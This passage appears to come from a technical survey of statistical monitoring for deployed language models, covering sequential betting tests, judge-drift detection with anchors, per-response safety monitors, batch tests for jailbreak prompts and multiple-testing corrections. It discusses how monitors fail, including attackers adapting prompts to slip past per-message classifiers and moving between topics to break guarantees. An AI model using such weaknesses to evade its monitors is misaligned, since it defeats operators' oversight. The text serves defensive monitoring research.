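*Prediction-Powered E-Values* (2025) develops this idea for betting tests in general. A cheap model predicts every label, and a random sample of true labels corrects the predictions. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) applies the idea to the average loss of a deployed model. In *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), the developers of the GLIDE software library test such a monitor on simulated streams. Each stream had 50 batches of 500 records. In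 each batch, 50 records had human labels, and the other 450 had labels from a proxy that overstated the risk. These methods estimate a level of harm, so using them to test for dependence requires the changes described above.

Human labels can be biased too. Native speakers labeled the test messages that Sabadin and colleagues used. The annotators' balanced accuracy (the average of accuracy on hateful and on harmless messages) ranged from 99% in English to 70% in French. The French annotators called 55% of the harmless look-alikes hateful.

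### Labels that arrive late

Reviewers may take days to label an output, and users may complain weeks later. If the operator bets on records in the order their labels arrive, the delay can create dependence between inputs and harm in the labeled records. Suppose reviewers label most outputs within a day but send harmful ones in the minority language to a specialist, who takes a week. During the first week, the labeled records contain no harmful outputs in that language, even if harm is equally common in all languages.

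The operator can avoid this by betting in the order of the requests and waiting until both records in a round have labels. The slowest label then determines how far the test lags behind the requests. For complaints, which may never come, the operator can define Y as "a complaint within seven days" and bet on each record after a week. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) point out in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* that true labels may not be available at all.

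### Replacing the classifier midway

A new classifier changes the scores even if the outputs stay the same. SKIT tolerates this if the new classifier's errors do not depend on language, because only the distribution of Y changes. If the new classifier starts wrongly flagging text in the minority language, SKIT will eventually raise an alarm. With a tracker of the overall harm rate, any stricter classifier can make the system look more harmful.

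*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) proposes a way to tell whether the monitored system or the judge has changed when the judge is a language model. Before monitoring begins, the operator sets aside a fixed collection of human-labeled outputs, called anchors. The current judge regularly rescores some of them, and a second betting test monitors the gap between its scores and the human labels. Changes in the monitored system can't affect the anchors, so an alarm from this test points to a change in the judge.

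The judge's drift may also trigger the main monitor, possibly before it triggers the anchor test. Li's rule therefore attributes the alarm to the judge if the anchor test raises an alarm before the main monitor does or within a set number of items afterwards. If the judge and the system both change, the rule still attributes the alarm to the judge, because the main monitor's scores are no longer reliable.

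Li simulated streams of 1,200 scored answers and changed the judge after the first 300. When one Gemini model replaced another, the test detected the change in all 60 runs with 200 anchors and one rescored after every fifth answer, but in only four runs with 50 anchors and one rescored after every twentieth. A stricter scoring prompt was a harder case because it lowered the scores and could trigger the main monitor. With a waiting period of 300 items, the rule correctly identified the judge as the cause in 110 of 120 runs.

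Li also ran a conventional test on the anchor scores, comparing a rolling average with the baseline at the 5% level after every observation. This test raised false alarms in 75% of streams where nothing changed, compared with 3% for the betting test.

The method would need more anchors to protect a test for dependence, because an average over all anchors can hide a judge that has become stricter in one language and more lenient in another. The operator would need enough anchors in each language to compare each group separately.

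### Monitoring a response as it unfolds

In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) compared betting tests with a simpler method on language model outputs. Their monitors track one response or conversation at a time so that it can be stopped early if it is going wrong. After each step, an external model estimates the probability that the output is safe, and the monitor either raises an alarm or lets the output continue.

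The simple method raises an alarm as soon as this probability falls below a fixed threshold. The operator chooses the threshold using labeled examples from the same distribution as the traffic. One version limits the average false alarm rate over possible sets of examples. With a 5% limit and 99 safe examples, it picks the highest threshold that flags at most four of them. A stricter version keeps the rate below the limit with high probability over the choice of examples.

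The competing monitors come from a framework called e-valuator. They bet that the output is unsafe, using the likelihood ratio

M = probability of the scores so far if the output is unsafe / their probability if it is safe.

The anytime version raises an alarm when M reaches 1/α. The other version uses a lower threshold, set from the highest values of M in labeled safe examples. The two probabilities are unknown in both versions, so classifiers trained on labeled examples estimate their ratio after each step.

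Schirmer and colleagues used three kinds of data:

- **Mathematical reasoning:** step-by-step solutions to problems from the MATH dataset. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 90% of them and Mistral-7B solved 26%. An unsafe output here is a wrong answer.
- **Red-teaming conversations:** exchanges in which people tried to get harmful answers from a model, scored after each turn by the guard model Llama Guard.
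- **FineHarm:** single responses, scored word by word by a small model trained on this dataset.

| Data | False alarms | Power | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical reasoning | The anytime betting monitor exceeded its limit at 5% and 10% on Mistral; all others stayed within theirs | Highest for the anytime betting monitor at low limits; similar for the other betting monitor and the stricter threshold | Thresholds raised alarms about halfway through, betting monitors much later |
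| Red-teaming conversations | All within their limits | Highest for the betting monitor with the lowered threshold, but below 80% for all | Shorter for thresholds |
| FineHarm | All within their limits | Highest for the two thresholds, close to 100% | Shorter for thresholds |

The anytime monitor's high power on Mistral therefore comes partly from too many false alarms. The comparison of delays is also somewhat unfair, because each monitor's average delay covers only the unsafe outputs it caught. A monitor that also catches difficult cases late in the response will look slower.

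The quality of the safety score mattered more than the choice of monitor. On Mistral's solutions, Schirmer and colleagues replaced the external model with Mistral's own confidence in its words, which requires no extra computation. Power fell from over 90% to about 50% at a false alarm limit of about 30%.

None of this tests whether harm depends on the input across a log. An operator can calibrate a threshold for responses because each response ends and the operator can collect many complete examples. A log is one long sequence without a natural end, and its traffic may drift from the calibration examples.

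SKIT does not have the excess false alarms of the betting monitor, e-valuator, because SKIT's bets are fair with any witness function. E-valuator bets with a likelihood ratio, which is fair only if the probability in its denominator is correct, and e-valuator has to estimate that probability.

The score matters here too. An operator could use these monitors' alarms as Y in SKIT, but a false alarm limit of 5% per conversation is too high. In the running example, such a monitor could flag about 500 harmless outputs for every 29 harmful ones. Even if it caught every harmful output and its errors did not depend on language, SKIT would need about 11,500 rounds with the ideal witness and the best stake.

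### Testing a batch of prompts

Attackers can adapt their prompts until they get past a classifier that judges one message at a time. *Adaptive and interpretable two-sample test as a batch-level tool for AI safety*, a 2026 ICML workshop abstract, proposes testing whole batches of prompts instead. A two-sample test compares the batch with a reference collection that contains no attacks. The test uses the model's hidden states, which are the network's internal values as it processes each prompt, and learns which features distinguish the batch from the reference.

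The method detected attacks significantly better than standard two-sample tests on a collection of jailbreak prompts for Llama 3. The features it found also divided the jailbreaks into direct requests and requests set within an elaborate scenario.

This approach needs no harm score, so a classifier's errors can't affect it. But it tests whether the prompts have changed, not whether they lead to harm. If a school starts using the chatbot for homework, the batch may differ from the reference for a harmless reason. The abstract describes a calibrated test for each batch but mentions no guarantee over repeated batches. An operator who tests a new batch every day at the 5% level would therefore have a 51% chance of a false alarm within two weeks, as calculated earlier.

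### Fifty monitors at once

An operator may want to know in which topics harm depends on language. Suppose the operator runs a separate SKIT for each of 50 topics, pairing records only within a topic. If the 50 tests are independent and each has a false alarm rate of 5%, the chance of at least one false alarm is 92%.

The table shows invented wealths after some months of monitoring. The last column gives thresholds for a method described below.

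| Topic, by rank | Wealth | Threshold for this rank |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,600 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 700 | 500 |
| 3 | 410 | 333 |
| 4 | 260 | 250 |
| 5 | 90 | 200 |
| 6 | 25 | 167 |
| 7 to 50 | 15 in total | 143 to 20 |

Six topics have passed the usual threshold of 20. The operator can correct for the number of tests in three ways.

**Dividing α** equally among the 50 tests gives each a level of 5%/50 = 0.1%, so each threshold is 1,000. Only the first topic passes. The probability of any false alarm among all 50 is at most 5%. Raising the threshold from 20 to 1,000 makes the wait only about 2.3 times as long. Podkopaev and colleagues divided α this way when they tested the temperatures of four cities for dependence. Four cities form six pairs, so they used a threshold of 6/α, which is 120 at α = 5%.

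The operator can average the wealths of the 50 topics, which gives 4,100/50 = 82. This is above the threshold of 20, so the operator can conclude that harm depends on language in at least one topic, but not which one. The average always reaches 20 by the time any single topic's wealth reaches 1,000, so this method is at least as fast as dividing α among the topics.

**Limit the share of false discoveries.** The false discovery rate is the expected share of false rejections among all rejections, counted as zero if there are none. Wang and Ramdas (2020), in *False discovery rate control with e-values*, introduced a method called e-BH that keeps it below α:

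1. Rank the K wealths from largest to smallest.
2. Find the largest k for which the k-th wealth is at least K/(k × α).
3. Reject the null hypothesis for the k largest wealths.

The fourth-largest wealth, 260, exceeds 1,000/4 = 250, and no smaller wealth reaches its threshold, so the operator rejects independence in four topics. The guarantee holds however the wealths depend on one another, which is useful because the same users or attacks may affect several topics. For the same reason, Lindon recommends e-BH for software releases, where a single test may cover hundreds of measurements. But the 5% limit applies to an average over possible logs, so some of the four rejections may be wrong.

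#### Three complications

The first complication is that one monitor's data can reveal another monitor's future results. Wang, Dandapanthula and Ramdas show in *Anytime-valid FDR control with the stopped e-BH procedure* (2025) that each wealth process must remain fair given the data from all the monitors. Suppose two monitors use the same labels, but one receives them a week late. The operator then knows whether the late monitor will win its next bet. If that bet is equally likely to turn a wealth of 1 into 1.5 or 0.5, an operator who stops just before each loss has an average wealth of 1.25 instead of 1. Wang and colleagues prove that the problem disappears if each new outcome, given its input, is independent of all the earlier data from every monitor. A persistent attacker who moves between topics could violate this condition.

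Second, e-BH can withdraw a rejection, unlike a single test. If the fourth topic's wealth falls from 260 to 240, e-BH rejects only three topics. Using each topic's highest wealth so far would prevent this, but it can raise the false discovery rate above α. *Carefree multiple testing with e-processes* (Tavyrikov, Goeman and de Heide, 2025) gives an example with two true null hypotheses where the rate reaches about 1.08α. Averaging the highest wealths fails in the same way.

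Tavyrikov and colleagues repair the method by shrinking each topic's highest wealth M, for instance to √M − 1. A topic would then need a wealth of about a million to pass the threshold of 1,000 on its own, and none of the four topics in the example would pass. It is simpler to stop betting in a topic once its wealth reaches 1,000. Its wealth then stays fixed, so e-BH always rejects that topic's null hypothesis. Dividing α also avoids the problem because its threshold is fixed.

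Third, the guarantee does not extend to e-detectors with a finite average run length, which will eventually raise a false alarm. Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025), in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, point out that if nothing has changed, an operator who reports at the first alarm makes only false discoveries. They instead limit the false discovery rate divided by the expected length of monitoring. For a rate of at most 5% over an expected 10,000 time steps, this ratio must be at most 0.000005. With 50 detectors, the threshold for a single rejection is then ten million.

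#### One monitor or many

The operator could avoid these corrections by pooling all topics in one test, but that test may miss a problem confined to one topic. Li monitored five aspects of answer quality in six topics, which required 30 tests, each with a threshold of 300 at α = 10%. When quality fell slightly in one aspect and one topic, tests that pooled the topics never detected the drop, even when the strong judge scored 30% of the answers. The separate tests detected it at the same sampling rates, despite their higher threshold.

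Pooling also brings back the problem that speakers of different languages may ask about different topics. Testing each topic separately avoids this but leaves fewer harmful outputs for each test. If the harmful outputs in the running example are spread evenly over 50 topics, SKIT still needs about twelve in the minority language for each topic, so the operator waits about 50 times as long, even before correcting for the number of tests.

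### Evidence from deployed systems

No published study appears to have used SKIT, or any other sequential kernel independence test, on the logs of a deployed language model. Podkopaev and colleagues, Xu and colleagues, and He and Sutherland ran their experiments on other data, such as temperatures, simulated brain cells and insurance premiums.

None of the closest studies runs an anytime-valid test of dependence on real traffic from a deployed language model. *Graph-Based Testing of Conditional Mean Independence* (2026) uses a test for a related kind of dependence to evaluate language models, but with a fixed sample. Zhou and colleagues provide an anytime-valid guarantee and study a real language model task, but they audited a set of clinical notes instead of monitoring traffic. Li uses real judges and answers but simulates the streams. The Netflix tests that Lindon describes run on live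 software, but they compare two releases instead of testing for dependence.

Vadlamani and colleagues present continuous statistical auditing of deployed AI as a goal for future research. They note that safety, unlike some legal standards of fairness, often lacks a definition precise enough to test.

A first trial could use WildChat, a public dataset with toxicity scores from two classifiers, instead of a company's private data. A researcher could replay the conversations in chronological order and compare SKIT's alarms for the two scores. An alarm for only one score would suggest that the classifiers' errors affect the alarms. Repeated users would be a serious obstacle. In the largest group that *RAW* analyses, 92.9% of the 36,410 conversations came from an address with more than one conversation in the group.
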